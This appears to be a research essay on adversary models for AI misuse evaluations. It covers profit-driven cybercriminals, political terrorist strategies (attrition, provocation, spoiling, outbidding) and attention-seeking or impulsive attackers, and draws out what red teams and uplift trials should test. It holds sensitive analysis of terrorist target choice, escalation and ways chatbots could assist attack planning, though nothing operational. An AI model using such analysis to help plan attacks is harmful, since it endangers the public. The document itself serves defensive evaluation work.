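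With the best AI available in October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the estimators expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and partly because they gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Estimated risk was higher still for an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. AI has improved so much since October 2025 that this second setting is probably closer to present conditions.

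The largest of the four factors varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The estimators thought that the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would limit how often existing groups attacked. The study measured each factor's share of the total change in risk on a logarithmic scale. For instance, if AI doubled the number of attackers and made each attack 50% more likely to succeed, total risk would triple, and the extra attackers would account for 63% of the change.

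This complicates the prediction that AI helps criminals mainly by increasing the number of attacks. That number also grows when new attackers join, and the study found that total attacks increased most in phishing and data theft. An evaluator who measured only how many phishing emails an AI could write would miss new attackers, higher success rates and larger losses.

The numbers are shaky. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, and AI-simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. In the scenario both groups assessed, the humans expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The models also measure victims' losses rather than attackers' income. A company might spend $1 million on recovery after refusing to pay a ransom, and the attacker would get nothing. Defenders can use losses to set priorities,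 but they need to know the attacker's income to judge whether a profit-seeker would continue.

### Hospitals, brokers and state thieves

Ransomware attacks on hospitals are consistent with the idea that profit-seekers avoid unnecessary harm, because the threat to patients pressures the hospital to pay. Suppose an attempt on an ordinary firm has a 3% chance of producing a $100,000 ransom, and an attempt on a hospital has a 6% chance. The attempt on the hospital is then worth $3,000 more on average, and a gang that cares only about money will choose the hospital unless the added police attention costs more than that. Some experts in the SaferAI study expected AI to make this worse by enabling "nastier" ransomware that threatens patients.

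A profit motive can explain attacks on hospitals, but not every decision the attackers make afterwards. In 2021 the Conti gang crippled Ireland's public health service, then handed over the decryption key for free while still threatening to release patients' data. The gang may have feared the police, worried about its reputation or even felt guilty. A red team playing a profit-seeking attacker should therefore not assume that the attacker will spare hospitals, or behave predictably once lives are at risk.

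Criminals also misjudge their prospects. In Herley's example, an attacker overestimates the number of potential victims tenfold, the gain fivefold and his own skill at picking targets, and earns nearly 7,000 times less than he expected. Beginners who don't know their break-even point may continue with attacks that lose money. Cheap AI could lower the cost of such mistakes.

When criminals sell tools or access, the money model describes the seller but not the buyer. In the SaferAI scenario, the broker's work ends once the stolen passwords are on the market. The study assumes that the buyer uses them for ransomware, but acknowledges that others may buy them for different purposes. Suppose a ransomware gang would pay $5,000 for access to a power company, while a political group would pay $20,000. The higher price would justify more effort by the broker, and the damage would depend on what the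 political group wanted. An evaluator would need one adversary model for the sale and another for the attack.

State-run theft is the hardest case for a model that assumes attackers want money. UN investigators and US officials have accused North Korea of using stolen cryptocurrency to fund its weapons programs. The model may predict targets well, since these thieves need assets that are valuable and easy to move. It is less reliable for predicting when they will stop, because sanctions limit the state's legal ways of earning money and further penalties may add little to those it already faces.

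A safeguard that reduces the proceeds of each theft would make Becker's criminal less likely to steal, but it could lead a state that needs a fixed sum to steal more often. A state that needs $100 million must succeed at ten thefts if each brings in $10 million, and at twenty if a safeguard halves the proceeds.

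## Adversaries who attack to win political aims

A state that steals cryptocurrency to pay for missiles wants the money for a political purpose. Other adversaries pursue political aims more directly, by hurting people to make a government or population change what it does. The strategic model, political scientists' standard account of such groups, treats them much as Becker treated burglars but measures the return in political change instead of dollars.

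### The strategic model

Max Abrahms, a critic of the model, summarizes it in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008) as the claim that people resort to terrorism when the political gains they expect from it, minus the losses, exceed what they expect from other forms of protest. This assumes that the group has fairly stable political preferences, so that a group fighting for self-rule this year will still want it next year. It also assumes that the group compares violence with alternatives such as strikes and elections, and chooses violence only when it has the highest expected political return.

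Let V be the value a group places on winning. Violence has a chance p of winning and costs c, while the best peaceful method has a chance q and costs k. Violence is the better choice when

p × V − c > q × V − k

Suppose a bombing campaign has a 5% chance of success and costs 30 units, while marches have a 3% chance and cost 5. If V, the value the group places on winning, is 1,000, bombing is worth 20 and marching is worth 25, so the group marches. If V is 2,000, bombing is worth 70 and marching is worth 55, so a more committed group chooses bombing. But if marches also had a 5% chance, marching would be the better choice however committed the group was.

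Groups can fit this model and still make bad decisions. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) borrows the economist Herbert Simon's distinction between choices that achieve their goal and choices that follow from a reasoned process. The model requires only that a group reason its way to a choice, even if it starts from false beliefs.

The model also describes organizations better than individuals. Kydd and Walter (2006) point out in *The Strategies of Terrorism* that a suicide bomber may want a reward in the afterlife, revenge for a relative or money for his family, while the organization that sends him usually has a political objective. They coded the aims of 42 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations. Thirty-one wanted regime change, 19 wanted territory, four wanted policy change and one wanted to preserve the status quo. Some had more than one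 aim.

### Five strategies and their audiences

Kydd and Walter treat terrorism as costly signaling, which means proving something by taking an action that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. Terrorist groups are usually too weak to get their way by force, so they try to change what other people believe. Threats alone rarely work because anyone can make them. If al-Qaida had only warned on September 10, 2001, that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless US troops left Saudi Arabia, the warning would have had much less effect than the attacks. Kydd and Walter identify five strategies, which differ in what the group wants to prove and to whom.

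In attrition, the group tries to convince an enemy government that the group can keep inflicting harm until the disputed policy is no longer worth keeping. This works best against a government that has little at stake, can't easily retaliate and has a low tolerance for losses. The United States left Lebanon after a 1983 bombing killed 241 people, but responded to September 11 with wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

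A group intimidates the population by punishing officials, or people who break its rules, to show everyone else that the government can't protect them. The Taliban, for example, beheaded the principal of a girls' school to intimidate others who might educate girls.

A group using provocation attacks the government, hoping it will overreact and harm civilians, which may persuade moderates to support the group. For this to work, the government has to be capable of what Kydd and Walter call "middling levels of brutality." A government willing to commit genocide would wipe out the group's potential supporters, and one that strictly respects human rights won't overreact.

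Spoilers try to wreck a peace deal by convincing the enemy that moderates on the spoilers' own side can't be trusted. An attack is more damaging when those moderates look strong, because the enemy then suspects they could have prevented it. According to Kydd and Walter, Hamas stepped up its attacks before the Israeli elections of 1996 and 2001 to turn voters against the more conciliatory Labor Party.

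Outbidding occurs when several groups compete for the same supporters and each uses violence to look more committed than its rivals. Because the violence is meant mainly to impress those supporters, an outbidding group may keep attacking even when it wins no concessions from the enemy.

### What each strategy implies for scale and weapons

In the doctoral thesis *Calibrated Killing*, Mihell-Hale (2024) predicted how much violence each strategy would involve and compared the predictions with ten campaigns between 1970 and 2014. In the table, "hard" targets are well defended and "soft" targets are not. Mihell-Hale judges whether a weapon is sophisticated by what is available locally, so a rifle may count as sophisticated in one country but not in another.

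| Strategy | Main audience | Casualties | Targets | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Enemy government and public | High | Hard and soft | Sophisticated |
| Intimidation | Population the group wants to control | Low, with possible massacres | Officials and disobedient civilians | Sophisticated |
| Provocation | Potential supporters | Low, rising if the government doesn't overreact | Hard, unless supporters live elsewhere | Sophisticated |
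| Spoiling | Enemy considering a peace deal | Low, rising if talks continue | Soft | Basic at first |
| Outbidding | Supporters shared with rivals | High | Hard and soft | Sophisticated |

In attrition, more deaths mean more pressure. Intimidation has to be selective, because people will obey only if they believe obedience keeps them safe. A provocateur needs an attack serious enough to enrage the government but small enough that the response looks excessive. A low-effort attack at the right moment may be enough for a spoiler, since the other side often sees only that the violence has continued.

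A red team would therefore test different things for each strategy. Someone who wants to disrupt peace talks next week needs a simple plan quickly. An intimidation campaign depends on knowing who has disobeyed and where they live. A chatbot that refuses every question about explosives might still help such a campaign by compiling a list of names.

Of the 30 individual predictions (three for each campaign), 22 held and four partly held. This count overstates how well the predictions did, because some were hard to fail. The prediction for provocation counted as confirmed both when the Kosovo Liberation Army kept casualties low throughout and when West Germany's Red Army Faction started low and then escalated. The clearest failure was the prediction that outbidding groups would kill many people. The Basque group ETA killed few people per attack even while competing with rivals, apparently because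 its supporters would have objected to more deaths.

### Restraint and its limits

ETA's behavior fits a common argument that political groups avoid indiscriminate mass killing because they depend on supporters for money, recruits and hiding places. Suppose a group kills ten people in a bombing and loses 50 supporters, but the government's harsh response brings in 200, for a net gain of 150. If it kills 1,000 people instead, it might lose 600 supporters and gain only 100, because the same response now looks justified. The Real IRA opposed the Northern Ireland peace process, but according to Mihell-Hale, the deaths from its bombing of Omagh strengthened support for peace and turned people against the group, which then tried to keep casualties low.

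A group that wants to govern a territory also has reason not to contaminate it or kill the people who live there. If the group hopes to negotiate, it has to be able to stop the harm, because a government gains little by conceding if the harm will continue anyway. A group can't call off an epidemic the way it can a bombing campaign. A contagious pathogen might also reach the group's own supporters. These reasons apply much more strongly to contagious diseases than to explosives or a poison that stays where someone releases it.

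However, Kydd and Walter argue that enormously harmful weapons are "particularly attractive" to groups pursuing attrition, because greater destruction makes a government more likely to concede on important issues. A group could also use such a weapon only as a threat, which avoids the problem of being unable to stop. Political groups may therefore want a mass-casualty weapon even if they are reluctant to use it, so a developer can't leave these groups out of weapons evaluations.

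Supporters' opinions also do little to protect people the supporters don't care about. Chechen rebels carried out some of their deadliest attacks in parts of Russia outside Chechnya, including the one on a school in Beslan. Algeria's Armed Islamic Group massacred thousands of villagers whom it suspected of switching sides.

Provocation and outbidding can give a group reason to escalate. If small attacks don't provoke the government, the group may try a larger one, and if a rival carries out a spectacular attack, other groups have to do more to compete. Hamas killed over a thousand people in its attack of October 7, 2023, apparently expecting a severe Israeli response. Mihell-Hale notes that this attack doesn't match the usual pattern of provocation, a series of attacks that starts small, and suggests studying "provocation events" separately.

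Leaders who want restraint may not get it. *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Abrahms, 2015) reports that operatives become more likely to attack civilians as they move further from their leaders and gain autonomy. If an operative uses a chatbot, his leaders' political calculations may not predict what he asks for.

### Limited and maximal aims

*Do the Means Match the Ends?* (Talibova and Wayne, 2017) tests whether the size of a group's demands affects its tactics, using data on 69,540 attacks by 600 groups between 1970 and 2015. It classifies preserving the status quo, changing a policy and gaining autonomy as limited aims, and secession, regime change, social revolution and empire as maximal aims.

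They reasoned that a government might grant a limited demand to end the violence, so groups with limited aims should choose attrition, with frequent, simple attacks on civilians. Because no government will agree to its own overthrow, groups with maximal aims should prefer provocation, with rarer and more sensational attacks on government targets, and use the backlash to grow. *Rational Extremism* (Lake, 2002) models a dispute as the division of something worth 1, with each side's share depending on how it would fare in a fight. A group that could get only 0.1 today might refuse to settle, hoping that recruits won through provocation will get it 0.3 later.

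The results partly supported the predictions. Groups with limited aims targeted civilians in 38% of their attacks, and groups with maximal aims did so in 27%. Groups with maximal aims used "sensational" weapons in 56% of attacks, compared with 49% for groups with limited aims. After controlling for factors such as ideology and size, attacks by groups with maximal aims killed or wounded about 1.2 more people on average. The two kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they attacked.

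These differences are too small for an evaluator to infer tactics from aims with any confidence. Even groups with limited aims mostly attacked government targets, and the statistical model explained less than 1% of the variation in casualties. The "sensational" category also combines ordinary bombs with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and bombs are far more common, so the result is almost no help in predicting who would want a pathogen.

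### Does terrorism win concessions?

Under the strategic model, violence should increase if it works. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, Pape (2003) catalogued 187 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001. In later work covering the period to 2003, he linked six of eleven suicide campaigns to significant policy changes by the target state and called a success rate of about 50% remarkable.

Abrahms reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2006 by comparing the stated goals of 28 groups on the State Department's list with what they achieved. The groups met three of their 42 objectives, or 7%. The rate rises to only 17% if minor progress counts as success. For comparison, he cites a study that found a 34% success rate for economic sanctions, which few people consider very effective.

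| | Objectives | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 8 | 3 |
| Ideological change or destruction of a state | 25 | 0 |
| Other | 9 | 0 |

Hezbollah achieved two of the three successes by driving foreign peacekeepers and later Israeli forces out of southern Lebanon. Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers achieved the third by gaining control of territory. Both groups attacked mostly military and diplomatic targets. Groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their objectives. Abrahms argues that governments infer a group's aims from the damage it does, so a group that bombs civilians seems to want to destroy their society even if its actual demand is modest.

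Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a victory. Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, while Abrahms points out that the number of Israeli settlers was growing rapidly. Ten of Pape's eleven campaigns targeted just three countries. *Design, inference, and the strategic logic of suicide terrorism* argues that Pape's data can't show whether occupation or religion makes suicide attacks more likely, because they include only cases in which groups used such attacks.

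Abrahms's sample has its own bias because all 28 groups remained active after 2001, so it excludes any group that had already won and disbanded. Kydd and Walter mention campaigns in Cyprus, Palestine and Aden that helped persuade Britain to leave. The 7% figure may therefore be too low, although Abrahms is probably right that attacking civilians seldom wins large concessions.

Even a 7% chance of success could be a group's best option if peaceful methods have a 1% chance and require similar sacrifices. It is harder to explain why groups with limited aims attack civilians more often than other groups do, if such attacks make concessions less likely. They may have miscalculated, or their members may mainly want something other than political change, such as belonging. *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, a reply to Abrahms, defends the strategic model by arguing that a group's internal dynamics can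 explain behavior that looks irrational from outside.

In an adversary model, a group's beliefs about whether its method works matter more than the method's true success rate. Osama bin Laden cited American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia as evidence that the United States would give in. A red team shouldn't assume that a political group will stop just because its method usually fails.

### Deterring political groups

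In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) argue that terrorists can be deterred, contrary to skeptics who consider them irrational, willing to die or impossible to find. They define deterrence as making an action worse for those who take it while offering something better to those who refrain. A state can threaten punishment or make attacks less likely to succeed, which they call deterrence by denial.

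The threat of punishment can deter less committed people, such as financiers, especially early in a plot. Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 100 units. On the day of the attack, when it has an 80% chance of success, he would withdraw only if his expected punishment exceeded 80 units. During early planning, when the chance might be 5%, an expected punishment above 5 units would be enough. Even a small risk of detection could therefore discourage some people while they are still asking a chatbot general questions.

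Highly committed members of a group may not fear prison or death, but they care about their cause. If the group's demands partly overlap with what a state can accept, the state can threaten the political goal itself. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend granting some of the demands of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines, and withdrawing those concessions if it cooperates with al-Qaida. Israel and Hezbollah reached a narrower bargain in 1996, when Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. The fighting in southern Lebanon continued, but Trager and Zagorcheva, writing shortly before the 2006 war, judged that the limits had generally held.

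A state facing several groups could threaten to focus on the most dangerous one. Each group would then have a reason to be less violent than the others, which could discourage mass-casualty attacks without ending smaller ones.

Bargaining fails when a highly committed group wants what the state can't accept. Trager and Zagorcheva placed only parts of the al-Qaida network in this category from the US perspective. Such a group may pause its attacks to prepare a larger one, so a quiet period doesn't prove that deterrence is working. Denial can still help, because a group gains less from attacking if it can reach only minor targets.

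### States and their proxies

Governments also cause harm for political ends, but Kydd and Walter exclude them because their opportunities and constraints are so different. A group demonstrating its resolve needs publicity, whereas a state stealing weapons designs wants to go unnoticed. In the SaferAI study's two sabotage scenarios, a state gains access to a power utility to be able to cause an outage during a future crisis, so a test that measured only immediate damage would miss most of the danger.

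States also have more patience and money than almost any terrorist group. They can replace banned accounts, hire specialists or develop their own AI models. A state with a weapons program already employs scientists, so an uplift trial would need expert participants, as with Zhang's microbiologist. The trial should measure whether the AI system saves the experts time on a difficult problem over several months.

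A state is easier to punish than a hidden terrorist cell because it has territory, trade and a government. Trager and Zagorcheva expect a powerful state's retaliation to depend on the scale of the attack. A government might therefore risk sponsoring small attacks but avoid supporting a very large one. This assumes that the victim can identify the sponsor, and governments presumably use proxies (groups that act on a state's behalf) partly to make that harder.

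A proxy and its sponsor need separate adversary models. Suppose a state gives $5 million to a group that previously had $20,000. The group moves from the second to the fourth of Zhang's money tiers, but it may still want the same territory and depend on the same supporters. It may also welcome retaliation that its sponsor fears, because a harsh response could bring it recruits. The sponsor can threaten to cut off the money, but this threat is much weaker once the group has what it needs for an attack.

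## Adversaries who attack for belonging, status or expression

A group that fights only for a political goal should stop once it reaches that goal. Yet Hezbollah did not disband after Israel met its demand and left southern Lebanon in 2000. West Germany's Red Army Faction lost one of its main causes when the Vietnam War ended, and it promptly took up the Palestinian cause. In *What Terrorists Really Want*, Abrahms argues that terrorist groups put their own survival ahead of their stated goals because their members mainly want one another's company. If he is right, many people who look like strategic-political adversaries are expressive ones, and neither concessions nor failure will reliably stop them.

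### Seven habits that don't fit the strategic model

Abrahms lists seven habits of terrorist organizations that the strategic model doesn't predict. The table pairs each with one of his examples and with a possible political explanation.

| Habit | Example | Possible political explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to win demands by attacking civilians | After IRA attacks on the public, fewer British people favored leaving Northern Ireland | The group overestimates its chances |
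| Using violence before other methods fail | Italian groups used it from the start of a protest wave, when legal protest was possible | Peaceful methods look slow or hopeless |
| Rejecting compromise | The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades met a 2001 Israeli offer of Gaza and most of the West Bank with a wave of attacks | The group distrusts the offer or expects a better one |
| Changing goals | The Abu Nidal Organization attacked Syria, then began working for it | The group needs a sponsor |
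| Attacking anonymously | Unknown perpetrators carried out 64% of attacks after 1968 | The target can guess, or the group fears retaliation |
| Fighting groups with the same goals | The Tamil Tigers wiped out other Tamil groups in the 1980s | The winner gets to lead the movement |
| Refusing to disband | The Red Army Faction found a new cause after Vietnam | Members expect prison if they stop |

Failure is common. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, quotes a study of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, only 4% of which obtained their demands. But people can sincerely pursue a goal by a bad method. Abrahms replies that they should learn from failure, citing the political scientist James Fearon's argument that after a few years of war each side should know fairly well how strong and determined the other is. Miscalculation therefore explains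 a two-year campaign better than a thirty-year one, and failure counts moderately against the strategic model.

The claim that groups don't treat violence as a last resort is a weaker objection to the strategic model. Abrahms cites studies that found more terrorist groups in countries with more freedom of expression and association, although a free press also reports more attacks. Jacob Shapiro, in a review for the *Special Double Issue on Terrorist Decision-Making* (Forest, 2012), cites later research that found more terrorism in dictatorships that give citizens fewer ways to influence politics, and in democracies where more institutions can block change. The strategic model also requires only that violence look like the best option, so a group doesn't have to try everything else first.

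Anonymous attacks are weak evidence too. The people an attack was meant to frighten may know who did it even if a database lists the attacker as unknown, and attackers in a long campaign don't need to claim every bombing separately. In *Rational Extremism*, Lake acknowledges that the September 11 attackers made no demands beforehand, but still argues that such violence can be strategic. Anonymity also fits poorly with the theory that attackers want fame. It fits better with the theory that they want to belong, since fellow members know who carried out the attack.

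Fighting between groups with the same goals is the easiest habit to explain politically. The Tamil Tigers destroyed their rivals and later won control of territory, one of only three successes Abrahms found in his 2006 study. In Algeria, two independence movements mainly attacked each other instead of the French in the early years of the war. Abrahms points out that they didn't disagree about what independent Algeria should be like, but the leaders of both could still have wanted to run it.

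A group's refusal to compromise is harder to judge. Abrahms argues that a partial concession is better than deadlock, so a group such as Hamas, which says it values the West Bank and Gaza, should accept them in exchange for peace. But a group that disarms may be unable to fight again if the government breaks its promise. Outsiders rarely know whether a group turned down a good offer or one it had reason to distrust.

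The strongest evidence is that groups change their goals and refuse to disband. France's Action Directe moved between opposing Israel, nuclear energy and the Catholic Church. When the mujahideen in Afghanistan learned in 1988 that Soviet troops would leave, they decided to stay together and look for another cause. A group that replaces its cause but keeps its members probably values the members more. But its leaders may be protecting their income or power instead of their friendships.

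Abrahms gives overall rates for failure and anonymity, but supports several of the other habits mainly with examples. Researchers are also less likely to study groups that settle early or quietly dissolve. The seven habits therefore show that the strategic model often fails, but not how often.

### Why people join

Abrahms bases his alternative on the study of ordinary organizations. Chester Barnard, an American business executive, argued in 1938 that people join an organization for personal rewards that may have little to do with its official purpose. The most important is a feeling of solidarity, and members who want it will try to keep the organization alive even when this makes its official goal harder to reach.

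A fair amount of evidence suggests that terrorist groups attract such people. Among 1,100 Turkish terrorists, interviewees were ten times more likely to say they joined because their friends were members than because of the group's ideology. A study of 516 detainees at Guantanamo Bay found that knowing a member of al-Qaida predicted involvement in terrorism better than believing in jihad did. Nearly half of the IRA members in another study were unaware of the discrimination against Catholics that the IRA emphasized in its statements. The founder of the Red Army Faction, when asked what kind of society his group hoped to create, replied that this was not their concern.

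But friendship may better explain how people get into a group than why they want to join. Suppose 1,000 people support a cause and 100 of them have a friend in an illegal group. If the group accepts only people a member vouches for, every recruit will come from those 100, even if they all join for political reasons. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study people who had a friend in the group but didn't join. Abrahms acknowledges that the field has few controlled studies or representative samples.

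He also claims that terrorist groups appeal mainly to lonely and alienated people, but the evidence conflicts. In a review that Gwern quotes, the anthropologist Scott Atran discusses interviews with the families of 32 of 34 Palestinian suicide bombers and concludes that suicide attackers are not typically friendless, fatherless or jobless. Shapiro describes a study of Bengali independence activists in which the violent activists had more education than the general population but less than the nonviolent activists. A researcher who studied only the violent activists, without comparing them to the nonviolent ones, could have concluded that education leads people to violence.

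One story comes closer to an experiment. In the early 1970s, the Palestinian organization Fatah wanted to close down Black September, its most committed unit. According to a Fatah general whom the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman interviewed, its leaders introduced about a hundred of the fighters to young women. They offered $3,000, an apartment and a nonviolent job to each man who married, plus $5,000 if the couple had a baby within a year. The general said that the men settled down, although nothing had changed politically, and refused even to travel abroad for fear of arrest. But this is one man's account of his own success, and money and orders from above may have mattered as much as marriage.

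### Competition as a strategic explanation

Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009), in *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, reply that the seven habits make sense given how a group's leaders relate to the people whose support they need. For instance, a leader who accepts a compromise might lose half of his fighters to a rival who rejects it. Refusing the deal would then be sensible for the leader, who needs followers to achieve anything, even though it would hurt the cause.

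Competition between groups could have the same effect, as in the outbidding that Kydd and Walter describe. The statistical evidence is mixed. *Tug of War* summarizes studies that test whether violence rises with competition, measured for example by the number of groups in a conflict. Three found a positive relationship and one found none. *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint* examined 290 organizations in civil wars between 1970 and 2018 and found that when competition becomes extreme, a smaller share of groups' high-profile attacks target poorly defended civilians. The study's explanation is that groups can get rid of rivals by fighting them directly, so they have less need to outdo them in attacks on civilians.

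Outbidding may also work only within part of the population. Shapiro cites research on Palestinian opinion which found that a secular group gained support after an attack, but only from supporters of other secular groups, not Islamist ones.

Abrahms (2013) raises a problem for both sides. He agrees that terrorists often want the benefits of a close-knit group, but finds little evidence that attacking civilians helps an organization grow, and points out that terrorist groups have few members compared with groups that avoid terrorism. This seems to conflict with his 2008 article, in which he said that attacks tend to bring in recruits and raise morale. Both could be true if an attack strengthens the bond between 50 committed members while putting off 500 people who might otherwise have joined.

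Neither side's evidence can settle the dispute. Interviews with recruits show something about why people join but little about why leaders choose a target, and data on attacks have the opposite weakness. The strategic model also becomes impossible to disprove if winning demands, beating rivals and pleasing members all count as strategy. Becker's model of crime has the same problem when it counts any pleasure as income.

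### Members, leaders and the organization

Much of the disagreement disappears if members, leaders and the organization can have different goals. A recruit may want friends, his commander may want a peace deal to fail, and the organization may do something that neither planned.

Junior members often have more reason than their leaders to attack civilians. Abrahms reports, from research with Phil Potter, that they may commit atrocities to win promotion, and that having fewer resources makes poorly defended targets more attractive to them. They also have less experience of how such attacks backfire politically. Abrahms and Potter also found that groups became more likely to attack civilians after drone strikes killed their leaders.

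Money affects behavior in a similar way. Shapiro describes the theory that groups with plenty of money to hand out attract opportunists, who are harder to discipline and more likely to abuse civilians. Foreign sponsors who can't see how hard a group is fighting may look for dramatic attacks as proof, so a leader who privately prefers restraint might approve one to keep the funding. Yet most members don't join simply for the money. A RAND study that Gwern cites estimated that members of al-Qaida in Iraq gave up at least half of their lifetime income by joining.

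A red team therefore has to decide which member of a group it is simulating. Suppose a commander tells a recruit to damage an empty government office as a warning, and the recruit wants to impress the others. The commander might ask a chatbot when the building is empty, while the recruit might ask how to make the attack bigger and how to film it. A test based on the commander's political goal would miss the recruit's more dangerous request.

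### What low casualties reveal about goals

In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern argues that if terrorists mainly wanted to kill, they would have learned to do it better. Most terrorist attacks kill nobody, and in one large database only about 35% injured anyone. Yet a few individuals with no organization and little preparation have killed dozens of people. In Gwern's view, terrorists prefer plots that are exciting to discuss with friends, and a patient, solitary approach would "spoil the fun."

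This inference is weaker the more often groups that want to kill fail to do so. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% estimate that a group mainly wants to kill. If 90% of attacks by groups with other goals cause no deaths, and 70% of attacks by groups that want to kill also cause none because the attackers bungle them, then one attack without deaths raises the chance that the group has another goal to only 56%. If groups that want to kill failed only 10% of the time, the chance of another goal would rise to 90%.

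Incompetence is clearly part of the explanation. The man who tried to bring down an airliner over Detroit in 2009 meant to kill people but killed nobody. Gwern replies that incompetence could explain one group, but not nearly all groups over many decades. That is a reasonable point about organizations with money and experience, but it is weaker for the many small groups that break up before they learn anything, because each new generation of beginners can repeat the last one's mistakes.

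A group can lack skill and still care whether its attacks succeed. Shapiro cites evidence from Israel that organizations assigned their more skilled operatives to harder targets, which suggests that they wanted the attacks to succeed. Groups with little money had good reason to start with small attacks they could pay for from current income.

Fear of capture also lowers casualties by making mistakes more likely. A group that wants to survive has to limit how many people know about a plan, how much they practice and how often they communicate. Someone who intends to die in the attack has less to fear, but the people who recruited and equipped him still want to avoid arrest.

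The comparison with lone killers has a more basic flaw, because it compares the deadliest individuals in history with ordinary terrorist attacks. Suppose lone attackers and terrorist groups each carry out 1,000 attacks, of which 990 kill nobody and 10 kill 50 people each. Both average 0.5 deaths per attack, but comparing the worst lone attacks with the average group attack would make lone attackers seem 100 times as deadly. Averages also hide large differences between groups. Phillips and Rethemeyer note that some terrorist groups kill few people or none, while others kill consistently.

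Even if low casualties show that killing isn't the main goal, they don't show that belonging is, because many political groups limit deaths to keep their supporters. Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?* (2010) describes what the psychologist Edward Jones called correspondent inference, the tendency to infer people's intentions from the effects of their actions. For example, a boy who notices that a room becomes quieter when his mother shuts the door will conclude that she shut it to keep out the noise. People similarly assume that terrorists intended whatever their attacks caused. They would make the same mistake if they concluded from a failed attack that nobody wanted deaths.

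Gwern's argument is still a useful reason not to assume that every attacker will choose the deadliest method an AI system could offer. It doesn't justify weaker tests for mass-casualty weapons, since those tests are about the groups that kill consistently.

### Lone attackers and their audiences

Even people who attack alone may want to belong. Gwern argues that most so-called lone wolves had ties to people who shared their views. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, had lived with other extremists and had help with the bomb. People can also find company online. Some jihadist forums awarded points that members could exchange for a differently colored username or a higher rank. One user boasted that the al-Qaida preacher Anwar al-Awlaki seemed to have answered his email, and said he hoped they would one day fight together.

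Other attackers want recognition from strangers. The student who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007 prepared videos and letters, and the man who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 reportedly spent two years on a 1,500-page manifesto. This work did not make the attacks deadlier, so both men presumably cared about having an audience, though they might have attacked without one. A manifesto can also serve a political goal. The clearest sign that an adversary is motivated by expression would be that he lost interest on learning that he would never be identified.

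Misuse evaluations that focus on weapons may overlook what an attacker who wants fame would ask a chatbot for. He may already own a gun and need help writing a manifesto, making a video or choosing a date people will remember. A better test would include those requests and check whether the chatbot detects that together they suggest a planned attack, even if each one looks harmless.

Imitators need even less technical help. In 2018, people in Australia began finding needles in strawberries. *Terrorism Is Not Effective* recounts that the original culprit may have planted only a few and copycats the rest. The copycats may have wanted to get attention, play a prank or be part of a national story. They already had the idea and the method from the news, so AI would have added almost nothing in an uplift trial.

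### Familiar methods and novel ones

Expressive adversaries have several reasons to prefer a familiar, dramatic method to one that might kill more people. The public immediately recognizes a bombing as an attack, but might mistake an unusual illness for a natural outbreak and give the attacker no credit. Weapons can also be part of how attackers see themselves. Oasis Center's *In the Mind of the Warrior Martyr* describes terrorists as fascinated by firearms and explosives, and calls guns their "icons." A group can also train together with familiar weapons, which presumably appeals to people who joined for the company.

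Familiar methods also seem more likely to work. Suppose a fame-seeker thinks a familiar attack has a 60% chance of success and would bring 100 units of attention, while a novel attack has a 10% chance and would bring 300. The familiar attack is worth 60 units on average and the novel one 30, so he chooses the familiar one. If an AI system raised the novel attack's chance of success to 30%, that attack would be worth 90 units and he would switch. A long history of attacks with guns and bombs is therefore weak evidence about what such people will do once other methods become easier. Being the first to use a method may also add to its appeal.

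### Small obstacles and impulsive people

Some attackers act on an impulse that might not have lasted. In 1982, a South Korean police officer got drunk after an argument with his girlfriend and killed more than 50 people with weapons he could get through his job. If getting the weapons had taken a week, he might have sobered up and not attacked anyone.

Suppose 100 people feel an urge to attack someone, and half of those who still feel it lose interest each day. If preparation takes four days, about 6 of them will still be interested at the end. If a chatbot reduces the preparation to one day, 50 will be. This is true even if the chatbot only provides information they could have found themselves. A refusal or a suspended account that delays them by three days could therefore be very effective, even though a determined person would get around it.

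Small costs seem to influence even people who expect to die or go to prison. Gwern reports that the 2009 airliner bomber chose Detroit over Houston or Chicago because the ticket was cheaper. But the price changed only his destination. The gunman who attacked a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 tried to buy body armor, failed, and went ahead without it. An obstacle to one part of a plan may only change the attack slightly, so developers shouldn't assume that everyone who acts quickly also gives up quickly. Most attackers who end up in court also seem to have planned for weeks or months, according to Zhang's data on US terrorism cases.

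Groups make quitting harder. Atran's review describes trainers who prepared suicide attackers in cells of three to six people, built up a shared commitment to die and usually had each of them record a farewell video. Someone who has made a promise to friends on camera will find it embarrassing to back out, even if he has private doubts. Gwern expects most people in online jihadist communities to be fairly harmless because online friends can't apply the same pressure. A red team could separately model a lone user who leaves after one or two refusals and a group member who keeps trying because other people are waiting for him.

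### When publicity recruits attackers

Attackers who want attention may choose a method partly because they have heard that it is frightening. Al-Qaida appears to have understood the value of publicity. Its English-language magazine *Inspire* boasted that a failed plot against cargo planes had cost only $4,200, which made attacking the United States sound affordable. Gwern notes that recruitment to al-Qaida rose after September 11, despite intense international pressure on anyone connected with the group.

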